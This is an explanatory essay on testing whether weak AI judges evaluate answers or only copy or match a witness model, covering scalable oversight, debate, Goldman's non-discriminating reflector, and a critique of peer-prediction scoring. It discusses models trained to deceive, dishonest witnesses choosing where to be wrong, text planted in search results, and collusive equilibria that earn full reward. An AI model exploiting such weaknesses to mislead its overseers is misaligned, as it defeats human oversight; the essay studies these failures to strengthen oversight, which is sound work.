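# Testing whether a weak judge evaluates answers or only repeats a witness

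## Judges, witnesses and the ways a verdict can be right

Language models now grade the work of other language models. A *judge*, which can be a model or a person, reads a question and a *candidate answer* and gives a verdict on whether the answer is right. A judge is weak when it is less capable than the systems whose answers it assesses. Before giving its verdict, a weak judge often sees an answer or argument from another model, the *witness*. If the verdict is right, the judge may have assessed the candidate answer or only repeated the witness, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

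*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An AI agent renting a car at Perth Airport proposes to look up the vehicle with the ID 657356933. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-8B, has to score whether that ID is right on a scale from 0 to 1. It cannot check, because the search results containing the ID run to 8,560 characters, the judge is shown only the first 1,000, and the ID comes at character 2,946. It gives the ID 0.00. A model more than three times as large then reads the whole record, without seeing the proposed ID, and writes a note with its own answer and where it found it. The proposed ID is correct, and the judge scores it 1.00 when this note is added to its input.

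The gain extends well beyond one booking. The researchers built a test in which the judge could see a wrong value but not the source of the right one, and measured how often the judge scored a correct value above a wrong one, where chance is 50%. Four judges did so between 40% and 49% of the time unaided, and between 98.4% and 99.6% of the time with a note naming the correct value. The judges themselves had not changed, so the improvement came from the note. When the researchers altered the note to name a wrong value, many verdicts on two of their three benchmarks reversed.

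### Why a weak judge has a witness

Much of the interest in weak judges comes from *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, studied it with a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, let ordinary people work on it with the model's help, and bring in the experts (or an answer key) only at the end. Participants in the study could question a chat assistant that made frequent mistakes. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, they beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The results come from four people per task and 100 questions, but they show why a judge would consult an unreliable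 witness.

A large language model (LLM) can also stand in for the human supervisor, which is much cheaper. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. It did worse on mathematics, where the answers it was judging misled it into misgrading elementary problems that it could solve on its own. On ten maths questions, each judged in two orders, it accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to reason step by step cut this to 6, and showing it a reference solution cut it to 3.

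Wrong answers are harder for a weak judge to catch when they come from stronger models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) pairs 15 models that produce solutions with 15 that check them. Weak producers contradict themselves and make other surface-level errors, which a checker can reject without having solved the problem. Strong producers make fewer of these errors, so a larger share of their mistakes are the kind a weak judge is least equipped to find, which is why the judge needs a witness.

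A witness may supply a bare answer, a worked solution or an argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees a proposed answer together with a critic's stance or argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question it, with *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses *peer prediction*, which scores an answer by how much it helps a weak model predict what another model answered, without judging whether the answer is correct.

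### Four sources of a correct verdict

Suppose that a small model has to judge two candidate answers, 20 and 23, to the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 60 are divisible by 4 or by 6?", and that the witness answers 20 and shows its working. The correct answer is 20, because there are 15 multiples of 4 and 10 multiples of 6, and five numbers (12, 24, 36, 48 and 60) are multiples of both. The answer 23 comes from the tempting mistake of multiplying 4 by 6 and subtracting only the two multiples of 24. The small model can get both verdicts right in four ways.

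The judge can *copy*, which means giving the witness's answer as its own, whether or not that answer is right. If the judge is asked for the solution and replies 20 because the witness did, it would have replied 23 if the witness had said 23. It can do this without understanding divisibility, and almost without seeing the question.

A judge can *match*, which means scoring a candidate answer by its resemblance to the witness's answer. If the witness says 20, the judge accepts 20 and rejects 23. The resemblance may be in wording or in meaning. A candidate who writes "a third of them" is right but shares no words with the witness, so only a judge that matches by meaning will accept the answer. Matching by meaning takes some competence, but the judge still doesn't need a view on which numbers 4 and 6 divide.

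*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally distinguishes verifying a response from matching it. Verifying a response $R$ to a question $Q$ means deciding whether $R \in A_Q$, where $A_Q$ is the set of all correct answers. Matching means deciding whether $R \equiv a$, where $a$ is one reference answer. Matching can be far easier. On problems from the MATH benchmark, a model with 1.7 billion parameters and access to the reference answer agreed almost perfectly with the true grades, scoring 0.97 on Scott's π, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without the reference and 0.98 with it. The small model outscored the unaided large one because its task was easier, and size made little difference when both models had the reference.

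The two tasks give the same verdicts only if $a$ is correct and every other answer in $A_Q$ is a paraphrase of it. For example, if the task is to name *any* number divisible by both 4 and 6 and the witness answers 12, a matching judge will reject a candidate answer of 24, even though both answers are correct.

The judge may also accept 20 and reject 23 without using the witness, either because the exercise was in its training data or because it can do the count itself. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tests a version of this in which judges first write their own answer and then use it as the reference. Their grading improves on questions they answered correctly but worsens on questions they answered wrongly, because they mark down correct answers from candidates.

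A judge's knowledge can override an instruction to follow a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told 13 models to grade against a reference answer and then swapped in a false one. The judges often rejected candidate answers that plainly agreed with the false reference. On science questions with a randomly chosen false reference, the share of verdicts in which Qwen-2.5-72B graded as instructed fell from 92.7% to 35.1%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop almost vanished when the judge already believed the false reference. This seems to be the opposite of what Ma and colleagues found, probably because the questions differed. A model can have firm beliefs about school science but not about the ID of a hire car.

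Lastly, the judge can reason about the working itself. For the solution that ends in 23, the judge tries a single number, 12. It is divisible by 4 and by 6, so the solution counted it twice, and it is not a multiple of 24, so the correction never removed the extra count. The answer 23 is therefore too high. The judge has not solved the problem, and perhaps could not have, but it would still reject 23 even if the witness had endorsed it. Much of the hope for scalable oversight depends on cases like this one, where checking a step takes less ability than finding the solution.

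A judge *evaluates* a candidate answer when its verdict depends on whether the answer is right, even after accounting for how closely the answer resembles the witness's. It can do this by using what it already knows or by *reasoning*, which means checking the steps or evidence provided. The distinction matters because a weak judge's knowledge is insufficient on hard problems, which are the ones where it needs a witness.

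Giving a judge more time to think does not ensure that it reasons about what the witness offers. Ma and colleagues let a 27-billion-parameter judge think before it answered, with the complete record in view. This raised its score from 85.5 to 90.3 without the note, but with the note the score fell from 96.0 to 94.7. A judge may also copy on one question and check the working on the next. The people in Bowman and colleagues' experiment beat their assistant, which they could not have done by copying alone, but the result doesn't show how often they already knew the answer and how often they caught the assistant in an error.

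### Why the source matters when accuracy is equal

When the witness is competent and honest, all four judges of the counting problem look the same. They differ when the witness makes the mistake about multiples of 24. The copying judge then answers 23, and the matching judge accepts 23 and, worse, rejects 20. The judge that knows the answer is unaffected, and the judge that tries the number 12 finds the error.

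Kenton and colleagues studied a version of consultancy in which the consultant chooses the answer it will argue for. On questions where judge and consultant had the same information, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge that always agreed with it would also have scored 84%, without correcting any of the 16% it got wrong. The actual judges did well when the consultant was right and badly when it was wrong, and the researchers warn that training a model on such verdicts risks amplifying the model's mistakes.

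The witness and the candidate often make the same mistakes, so disagreement between them can't be relied on to reveal an error. If both wrongly answer 23, a judge that only checks whether they match will accept the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, more so when they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors grow more similar as capability rises. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of ten LLM judges. They estimate that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the standard formula for equally correlated sources, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21).

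A dishonest witness is more dangerous than a mistaken one because it can choose where to be wrong. An honest witness may also rely on corrupt sources. Ma and colleagues point out that text planted in a search result could mislead the model that writes the note, and through it the judge. Human judges can be misled in the same ways. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, the overseer of a deployed system is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that people who believe a system knows more than they do are probably more likely to defer to it when they should not. The habit of deferring is hard to break because that belief will usually be true.

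It is unsettled how much judges evaluate answers rather than defer to a witness, and the answer may differ between people and models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges corrected themselves after hearing a debate. For weaker language models, the effect ranged from a significant improvement in accuracy to a decline.

### When copying is acceptable

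Copying and matching are sometimes right. A model that marks exam scripts against an official key should match answers to the key, and it need not re-derive the key itself. Chandak and colleagues recommend this kind of matching for benchmarks whose questions have a single correct answer.

A judge that only repeats a witness is acceptable under two conditions. Someone must have established, without relying on the judge, that the witness is reliable on questions of this kind, and nobody may present the verdict as an independent check. If a witness is right nine times in ten and a judge copies it, the verdicts are also right nine times in ten, and using them on those terms does no harm. But it is easy to break the second condition by accident. Reporting that two models agreed is harmful because readers will count one opinion twice.

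*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should weigh an AI system's output as one reason among others and not let it replace their own judgement, even where the system is more accurate than they are. That seems stricter than necessary for routine marking but about right for oversight. Ma and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own method. Although their note improved every judge they tested, they still advise sending high-stakes decisions to a person, or to a check that does not rely on the judge.

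## What copying and matching predict

To test whether a judge only repeats its witness, a tester first has to work out what the results would look like if it did. The *null hypothesis* is that the effect of interest, here evaluation, is absent, and the test checks whether the real data differ from what that hypothesis predicts. Copying and matching need separate null hypotheses because a copying judge gives an answer itself, while a matching judge scores someone else's.

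Under the *copying null*, the judge follows the witness equally often when the witness is right and when it is wrong. With $J$ for the judge's answer and $W$ for the witness's,

$$P(J = W \mid W \text{ is right}) = P(J = W \mid W \text{ is wrong}).$$

The rate at which the judge follows the witness doesn't have to be 100%. Suppose every question has two possible answers, the witness is right on 90% of them, and the judge follows it 80% of the time, whether the witness is right or wrong. The judge is then right on 74% of the questions, made up of 72% where it follows a correct witness and 2% where it happens to depart from a mistaken one. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, and the frequent disagreements could be mistaken for independent judgment. But whether the judge agrees with the witness on a question gives no information about whether the witness is right.

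Under the *matching null*, once we know how closely the candidate answer agrees with the witness's, the verdict carries no further information about whether the candidate answer is correct. In the language of information theory, the *conditional mutual information* between verdict and correctness is zero. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The conditional version measures the same reduction for someone who already knows a third thing. With $V$ for the verdict, $C$ for whether the candidate answer is correct and $R$ for its resemblance to the witness's answer,

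$$I(V;C \mid R) = \sum_r P(r) \sum_{v,c} P(v,c \mid r)\, \log_2 \frac{P(v,c \mid r)}{P(v \mid r)\,P(c \mid r)}.$$

The fraction compares how often a verdict occurs with a right or wrong answer to how often it would if verdicts and correctness were unrelated. The sum is zero exactly when the judge accepts right and wrong candidate answers at the same rate at every level of resemblance. A tester can therefore group the items by resemblance and compare the two acceptance rates within each group.

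### Goldman's non-discriminating reflector

The copying null has a precedent in the philosophy of expertise. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree on a subject the novice cannot assess. Counting how many other experts take each side can mislead the novice, because some of them may only be repeating others. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same beliefs, but a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own opinion. A rumour likewise becomes no more credible when a fourth person repeats it, if all four picked it up uncritically from the same place.

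The argument rests on Bayes' theorem. Evidence should shift our confidence in a hypothesis $H$ according to its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if $H$ is true divided by its probability if $H$ is false. Write $X$ for the fact that one expert believes $H$, and $Y$ for the fact that another does. The likelihood ratio for both facts together is

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}.$$

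The left-hand fraction measures the weight of the first expert's opinion alone. If the second expert is a blind follower, both probabilities in the right-hand fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1 and the second opinion adds nothing.

Goldman then shows that the follower need not be blind. The second expert might follow the first 80% of the time, or only 40%, and the right-hand fraction would still be 1 as long as that rate is the same whether $H$ is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. The second opinion adds support only if

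$$P(Y \mid X, H) > P(Y \mid X, \neg H).$$

If the witness is the first expert and the judge is the second, a non-discriminating reflector is a judge that satisfies the copying null. Suppose the witness is right 90% of the time, so the odds that its answer is right are 9 to 1. If the judge follows the witness 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the odds stay at 9 to 1 when the judge agrees. If the judge follows the witness 95% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, the judge's agreement multiplies the odds by 1.9, and the probability that the answer is right rises from 90% to about 94%. The matching null has the same structure, with the resemblance between the two answers in place of the first expert's opinion.

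Goldman's condition concerns whether the second expert can tell true from false, not how much they depend on the first. Goldman describes two ways the second expert could avoid the first one's mistakes. The two experts might reach their views separately, like two eyewitnesses to the same event. Or the second might listen to the first one's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and agree only after finding that those objections fail. A judge that works in the second way still evaluates answers, even though it relies on its witness.

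In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) criticizes a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that a hypothesis is more likely to be true when a more autonomous group of experts agrees on it. Dellsén treats autonomy as probabilistic independence and assumes that more and less dependent groups are equally likely to agree on the hypothesis if it is true. Since dependent groups agree more often overall, all their extra agreement must then occur when the hypothesis is false. Wright points out that the result reverses if the groups are instead assumed to be equally likely to agree on the hypothesis when it is false. The degree of dependence therefore doesn't determine how strongly agreement supports a hypothesis unless we also specify how the experts' opinions relate to the truth.

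A tester therefore can't detect copying by measuring how strongly the witness sways the judge. A judge that follows a correct witness 99% of the time and a mistaken one 60% of the time is heavily influenced, but it is a better check than a judge that follows both half the time. High agreement is also weak evidence of copying. Two sources that separately answer yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors will agree on 82% of the questions because both are usually right.

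### Coady's reply

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the numbers is often a bad idea but denies that a wholly dependent opinion never counts. Alves and Posselt illustrate the argument with a weather forecaster in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate. Suppose several sensible people know the forecaster's record and adopt the forecast because of it. They may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters, in which case their trust is evidence that this forecaster is worth believing. Coady objects that the formal argument holds the novice's probabilities fixed, when learning who defers to whom could reasonably change them.

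In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett otherwise argues that dependent opinions add nothing, but makes a similar concession for a student who copies a neighbour's answer in a logic exam. The copied answer adds a little support to the original if the student first confirmed that the neighbour was reliable, but none if the student would have copied from anybody.

A small calculation suggests that Goldman and Coady can both be right. Suppose a novice hears a witness answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. The novice thinks the witness is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who guesses. The witness's answer then has a 70% chance of being right. Suppose also that a judge can't assess the answer but has some sense of which witnesses are good. It follows good witnesses 90% of the time and poor ones 30% of the time, whether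 or not their answers are right. When the novice sees this judge follow the witness, the chance that the answer is right rises to 80%.

For either witness taken alone, the judge is a non-discriminating reflector. If the novice already knew which witness was speaking, the judge's agreement would add nothing, as Goldman's condition requires. The agreement gives information about the witness, which is useful only to someone who is unsure which witness is speaking. Coady therefore has a good point about the evidence a follower can provide, but a follower who chooses a witness well has still not evaluated the answer.

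This skill could mislead a tester who pools the results for both witnesses. With the same numbers, the judge follows 69% of all correct answers and only 40% of mistaken ones, far from the equal rates that the copying null predicts. The gap disappears when the tester computes the rates for each witness separately. A witness can also be good at some subjects and poor at others, so the tester may have to separate the subjects as well.

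### A matcher that beats an evaluator

The matching null is harder to test than it looks, because a judge that only matches answers can still score very well. Suppose each question has one correct answer, the witness is right on 90% of items, and the candidate is right on 60%, independently of the witness. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half the time. Every item then falls into one of five cases. A pure matcher accepts the candidate's answer if it agrees with the witness's and rejects it otherwise.

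| Cell | Share of items | Matcher's verdict | Is the verdict correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 54% | Accept | Yes |
| Same error | 2% | Accept | No |
| Only candidate right | 6% | Reject | No |
| Only witness right | 36% | Reject | Yes |
| Different errors | 2% | Reject | Yes |

The matcher is correct on 92% of items. A judge that evaluates answers imperfectly, giving the correct verdict 80% of the time in every cell, is 12 points less accurate. Selecting a judge by accuracy would therefore favor the matcher.

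The matcher's verdicts differ from a perfect evaluator's only in the "same error" and "only candidate right" cells, which together hold 8% of the items. The verdicts agree even when the witness is wrong if the candidate makes a different error, because the matcher correctly rejects the candidate's answer. A test of 500 questions would therefore have about 40 informative items, of which only ten would be shared errors.

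The matcher's score depends mostly on the witness. It is correct on every item the witness gets right and on a fifth of the rest. If the witness is wrong half the time, the matcher scores 60% overall and 20% on *witness-wrong items*, the questions the witness answers incorrectly. The evaluator stays at 80% throughout. With these candidates, the matcher outscores the evaluator whenever the witness is right more than 75% of the time, so a good witness hides the difference the tester is looking for.

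Conditional mutual information separates the two judges. The matcher's verdicts carry about 0.59 bits of information about correctness, against 0.27 for the evaluator. Once we know whether the candidate and witness agree, the matcher's figure drops to zero and the evaluator's to 0.08. The evaluator's figure is this small partly because agreement already leaves little uncertainty about correctness, since 96% of the candidate answers that agree with the witness are right. Acceptance rates show the difference more clearly. The evaluator accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whether or not they agree with the witness. The matcher accepts every answer that agrees with the witness and rejects all others.

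A tester should report those rates beside any estimate of mutual information in bits. Estimates from a limited sample tend to be above zero even when the true value is zero. One way to check for this is to shuffle the verdicts at random among items with the same level of resemblance, recompute the estimate, repeat this many times, and see whether the original estimate is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones.

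With real models, the matcher would probably be harder to detect, because their errors tend to coincide. Suppose the overall accuracies stay the same, but the candidate is right on only 20% of the questions the witness gets wrong, instead of 60%. If half of the joint errors are still identical, the cells that expose the matcher shrink from 8% of items to 6%, and its accuracy rises to 94%.

The result also depends on how the tester measures resemblance. Suppose the judge matches by meaning, the tester compares only wording, and a tenth of the correct candidate answers in the "both right" cell paraphrase the witness's. The tester will count those paraphrases as disagreements. If the shared errors all use the same words, the judge will seem to accept 47% of the right answers in the disagreeing group and none of the wrong ones, even though it has only noticed a resemblance that the tester's measure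 missed. The measure must therefore capture any resemblance the judge could be using, and baseline judges built to match by wording or by meaning help check this.

### Why a correlation in ordinary data is not enough

On ordinary questions, a judge may follow the witness less often when the witness is wrong even if it isn't evaluating the answers. The questions a witness gets wrong are usually harder, and a judge may hesitate over a hard question because it is long or obscure, or because the topic is unfamiliar, without having noticed anything wrong with the answer.

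In another example, half the questions are easy and half are hard. The witness is right on 98% of the easy questions and 82% of the hard ones, which again makes 90% overall. The judge follows the witness on 95% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, and within each half it follows right and wrong answers at the same rate. Over the whole set, the judge follows the witness 79% of the time when the witness is right and 64% of the time when it is wrong. The copying null predicts that these two rates are equal, so it fails by 15 points even though the judge has not assessed any answers.

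The gap is informative to somebody who can't tell the easy questions from the hard ones. The judge's agreement would raise that person's odds that the witness's answer is right from 9 to 1 to about 11 to 1. This resembles Coady's forecaster case, except that the forecaster's admirers had a sense of whom to follow, while the judge has a sense of when to follow. That skill could be useful, for instance for deciding which questions to send to an expert. But it doesn't protect against a witness that gives a wrong answer to an easy question, whether by accident or by design.

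Difficulty confounds the matching test in the same way. When the candidate and witness agree on an easy question, they are nearly always right, but on a hard question they are more likely to have made the same mistake. A judge that is stricter on hard questions will therefore accept shared wrong answers less often than shared right ones, so its verdicts will help predict correctness even after accounting for whether the answers match.

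Sorting questions by difficulty helps only as far as the sorting is accurate. The tester might sort them by the share of other models that fail each one, for example, but questions with the same failure rate can still differ in ways that affect both the witness and the judge. A cleaner method is to hold the question fixed and choose at random whether the witness gives a right or wrong answer, because difficulty is then the same on average in both conditions.

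Ordinary data can also make an independent judge look like a copier. Barnett imagines one person who tells a chicken's sex from its head movements and millions who tell it from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the one person judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, a bystander should regard the two answers as about equally likely, because everyone who uses the same method makes the same mistakes. Wright similarly compares agreement among ten identical experts who decide separately to checking the same evidence ten times.

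In the earlier problem of counting the numbers divisible by 4 or by 6, the tempting mistake gives 23. If the judge and the witness both make this mistake independently, they will agree, and the tester will record a case of following even if the judge never saw the witness's answer. A judge that always uses the witness's method agrees with it equally often whether the witness is right or wrong, so it satisfies the copying null exactly. Goldman's condition still gives the correct result, because the judge's agreement adds no evidence, but the judge need not have copied anything. To distinguish copying from a shared method, the tester needs the judge's answers to the same questions without a witness. The tester can also use those answers to identify a judge that rejects the witness's errors because it already knew the solutions.

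## The objection as it arose in peer prediction

Peer prediction never checks whether an answer is right, so it is natural to ask whether its scores reflect anything more than resemblance. Researchers first developed it to encourage people to report honestly when nobody can check their reports. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes) gives as examples customers who rate products online and crowd workers who tag images.

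Qiu and colleagues adapted the method to language models in a paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They report that a model with 135 million parameters can help separate honest answers from deceptive ones written by models more than a hundred times its size. They also raise the objection that honest answers may simply resemble one another, in which case the small model could be rewarding answers for resembling the majority.

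### How an answer earns its score

Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. Another model, the *expert*, then predicts what one participant, the *target*, answered. It does this once without help and once after reading the answer of another participant, the *source*. The source earns the improvement in the prediction. With $A_s$ for the source's answer, $A_t$ for the target's and $j$ for the expert, its total score is

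$$S_s = \sum_t \sum_j \left[\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\right].$$

Every participant takes a turn as source and as target. Despite its name, the expert may be far weaker than the participants, and it never sees the correct answer.

The paper illustrates the method with a law question about when the "best evidence rule" does not apply. The expert predicts twice how a participant called Grace would answer it. The first prompt contains the question, along with three earlier questions and Grace's answers to those three. The second prompt adds the answers of another participant, Eve, to all four questions.

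The score depends on the probability that the expert assigns to the answer Grace gave. A language model assigns a probability to each successive word or word fragment, given the text before it. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole answer. In the illustration, the log-probability is −309.0 without Eve's answer and −325.4 with it, so Eve earns −16.4 for this pairing. In a long answer, small changes at each word can add up to a difference of that size. Typical answers in the experiments were 300 to 1,000 words long and included the working, so the working influences the score much more than the final answer does.

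The expert corresponds to the judge and the source to the witness, because the expert reads the source's answer before it predicts. But the expert doesn't judge whether an answer is right, and the source receives the score. The target's answer serves as the reference. Matching here means that a source scores well only because its answer resembles the target's.

Qiu and colleagues explain the method with a courtroom analogy. The expert is a juror, the target is a defendant whose answer the juror tries to predict, and the source is an informant. They describe the defendant as the participant being evaluated, although the informant earns the score, which makes the roles easy to confuse. Each participant serves as both defendant and informant during a run, but only its rounds as informant affect its total score.

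### A puzzle with two answers

In slides that accompany the paper, Qiu and colleagues introduce peer prediction with a geometry puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4. The tempting answer, 3, is the ratio of the radii and omits the full turn that the small circle gains by travelling around the large one. The puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance test, and the person who set it got the answer wrong.

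The slides suggest that someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that other people will say 3, while someone who believes it is 3 is unlikely to guess that others will say 4. The better-informed person should therefore be better at predicting the other's answer. To test how far the score reflects this idea, we can consider two participants whose honest answers have the following probabilities, and an expert that knows those probabilities.

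| Answers | Probability | Source's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 3 | 0.50 | +0.17 |
| Source says 3, target says 4 | 0.15 | −0.42 |
| Source says 4, target says 3 | 0.15 | −0.42 |
| Both say 4 | 0.20 | +0.49 |

Each participant says 3 with probability 0.65 and 4 with probability 0.35. If their answers were unrelated, both would say 3 with probability 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.4225. The actual probability is 0.50, so agreement on 3 scores the natural logarithm of 0.50/0.4225, which is about 0.17. Agreement on 4 scores more because it would be less likely to happen by chance.

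A participant who believes 4 does better by saying so, even though most people say 3. Believing 4 raises the probability that the other participant believes it too from 35% to 57%, so saying 4 earns 0.10 on average, while saying 3 earns −0.17. A participant who believes 3 also does better by being honest, earning 0.03 on average against −0.21 for saying 4.

The expert needs only the four probabilities in the table to produce these incentives, so a spreadsheet could fill the role without any knowledge of geometry. The score is positive when the two answers agree and negative when they differ. It doesn't measure who is right, since none of the numbers would change if 3 were the correct answer.

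When the participants disagree, they also lose the same amount. The score in each round is the *pointwise mutual information* between the two answers,

$$\log \frac{P(A_s,A_t)}{P(A_s)\,P(A_t)},$$

which stays the same when source and target change places. The score therefore cannot identify which of two participants knows more, as the slides hope to do, if the expert's probabilities are consistent with one another. A ranking needs at least three participants, and on a single question it can favour the wrong ones. If two participants say 3 and one says 4, each of the two scores −0.25 and the one who is correct scores −0.83.

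### What Theorem 1 promises

A scoring rule is *incentive compatible* if each participant does best by being honest when everyone else is honest. Qiu and colleagues prove this for peer prediction (Theorem 1) when all participants and experts share a *prior*, meaning that they start with the same probabilities for every combination of answers. Honest reporting is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can expect to gain by changing only their own, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average payoff.

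The proof compares an honest source with one that changes its answer from $A_s$ to $\sigma(A_s)$. The expected cost of the change, for each target and expert, is

$$E\left[\log \frac{P(A_t \mid A_s)}{P(A_t \mid \sigma(A_s))}\right] \geq 0.$$

This is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. The expert's predictions are most accurate when they use the source's real information, so misreporting can't improve them. The proof of the claim about payoffs uses two facts. Honest participants earn, on average, the mutual information between their answers, and no rule for altering the answers can increase it.

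The theorem guarantees honesty only in the sense of reporting one's own answer, which may be false. A participant who sincerely believes the answer is 3 and reports 3 fully meets this standard.

It also leaves other equilibria in place. In the puzzle, honest participants earn about 0.06 per question on average. If everybody said 3 regardless of what they believed, and the expert knew this, every score would be zero, but nobody could gain by changing alone. If everybody said 3 when they believed 4 and 4 when they believed 3, and the expert knew that too, they would earn exactly as much as honest participants. Because a coordinated lie can equal the maximum payoff, that maximum gives little protection against collusion. The theorem covers only participants who deviate alone.

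A participant that knows something no one else knows may have no reason to report it. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues give the example of information that is unrelated to anything the other participant or the expert knows. Reporting it doesn't help to predict the others, so it earns no reward. They suggest using a large and varied group, in which a participant can't be sure that it alone has the information, but they call both this and their similar remedy for collusion unsatisfying. This problem matters for oversight because a strong model's most valuable contribution may be an insight that the other models lack.

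The shared prior is another strong assumption. Witkowski and Parkes call the dependence on one a significant obstacle to using peer prediction. A second theorem by Qiu and colleagues allows priors to differ by a limited amount if they come from the same population. Honesty is then approximately optimal once there are enough participants and experts. For example, when the two constants that measure variation add up to 1, limiting the gain from lying to 0.1 with 95% probability requires more than 600 participants and as many experts for a question with two possible answers. For free text of up to 1,024 characters, the requirement rises to nearly 800,000. These numbers are sufficient, and the method may work with far fewer, but the experiments used at most 16 participants, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them.

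Training raises a further difficulty because the model's behaviour keeps changing. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, point out that the usual result about truthful equilibria assumes Bayesian agents with fixed strategies. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* considers agents that learn while they interact. Several models assess another model's output and earn rewards according to a different measure of mutual information. The paper offers guarantees about their learning, but its scoring rule and set-up differ too much for its results to count as a replication of Qiu and colleagues' experiments.

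### Answers that predict themselves

The paper's Algorithm 1 differs from Theorem 1 in a way that matters for reproducing the method. Both loops run over all participants, so each answer also serves as its own target. The proof of Theorem 1 excludes these pairs. Algorithm 2, a variant in the appendix, also excludes them, although the paper describes averaging across experts as the only difference between the two algorithms.

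An ideal expert that has read an answer can predict the same answer with certainty. The source then earns $-\log P(A_s)$ from the pairing, which is larger for more surprising answers. In the puzzle, this bonus is 0.43 for saying 3 and 1.05 for saying 4. With only two participants, someone who believes 3 would now earn 0.46 by being honest and 0.84 by saying 4, so the bonus reverses their incentive. Each additional participant strengthens the incentive to be honest, but honesty is the better choice again only with four or more.

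The paper's law example includes these self-pairs in its totals. Grace's score of 33.8 includes 24.3 points for predicting her own answer. Without the self-pairs, the gap between Grace and the leader, Ruth, grows from 1.1 points to 9.5, but the order of the three participants stays the same. The bonuses are surprisingly small for an expert that could copy the text in front of it, so the numbers may be only illustrative. Anyone who repeats the experiments should check how the released code treats self-pairs and report results without them, especially for runs with two participants.

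### What the experiments found

Most of the experiments draw on the same pool of 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine. For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. Its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 34.2% after 7,000 steps. To repair the damage, they collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and ranked the answers by peer prediction with a 135-million-parameter expert. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones.

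Accuracy recovered to 43.2%, regaining a little over half of the lost accuracy. A model with only 2,000 steps of deceptive training regained about 60%. Training on the scores of an ordinary LLM judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The peer prediction scores therefore carried useful information about which answers were true. But three of the four participants were honest copies of the same model, so a rule that rewarded resemblance to the majority would also have scored honest answers higher.

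A separate experiment measured how well the scores identified deceptive participants. Within each run, all participants were copies of one model, prompted to be either honest or deceptive. The participant models had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. The *capability gap* was the participants' parameter count divided by the expert's.

The scores separated honest from deceptive participants better as this gap widened, which Qiu and colleagues call inverse scaling. Direct judging got worse as the gap widened. Its scores were worse than random guesses when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked well when they were more than 100 times its size.

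Their explanation is that a strong juror can work out the answer alone, so a source adds little. A weak juror relies on the source much more, which magnifies the difference between good and bad sources. That seems plausible, but matching text would produce the same pattern. A juror that can't solve the problem may predict the target's answer mostly by repeating numbers and phrases from the source's answer. Honest sources would then score well if their answers shared more of these with the targets' answers, even if the juror understood none of it.

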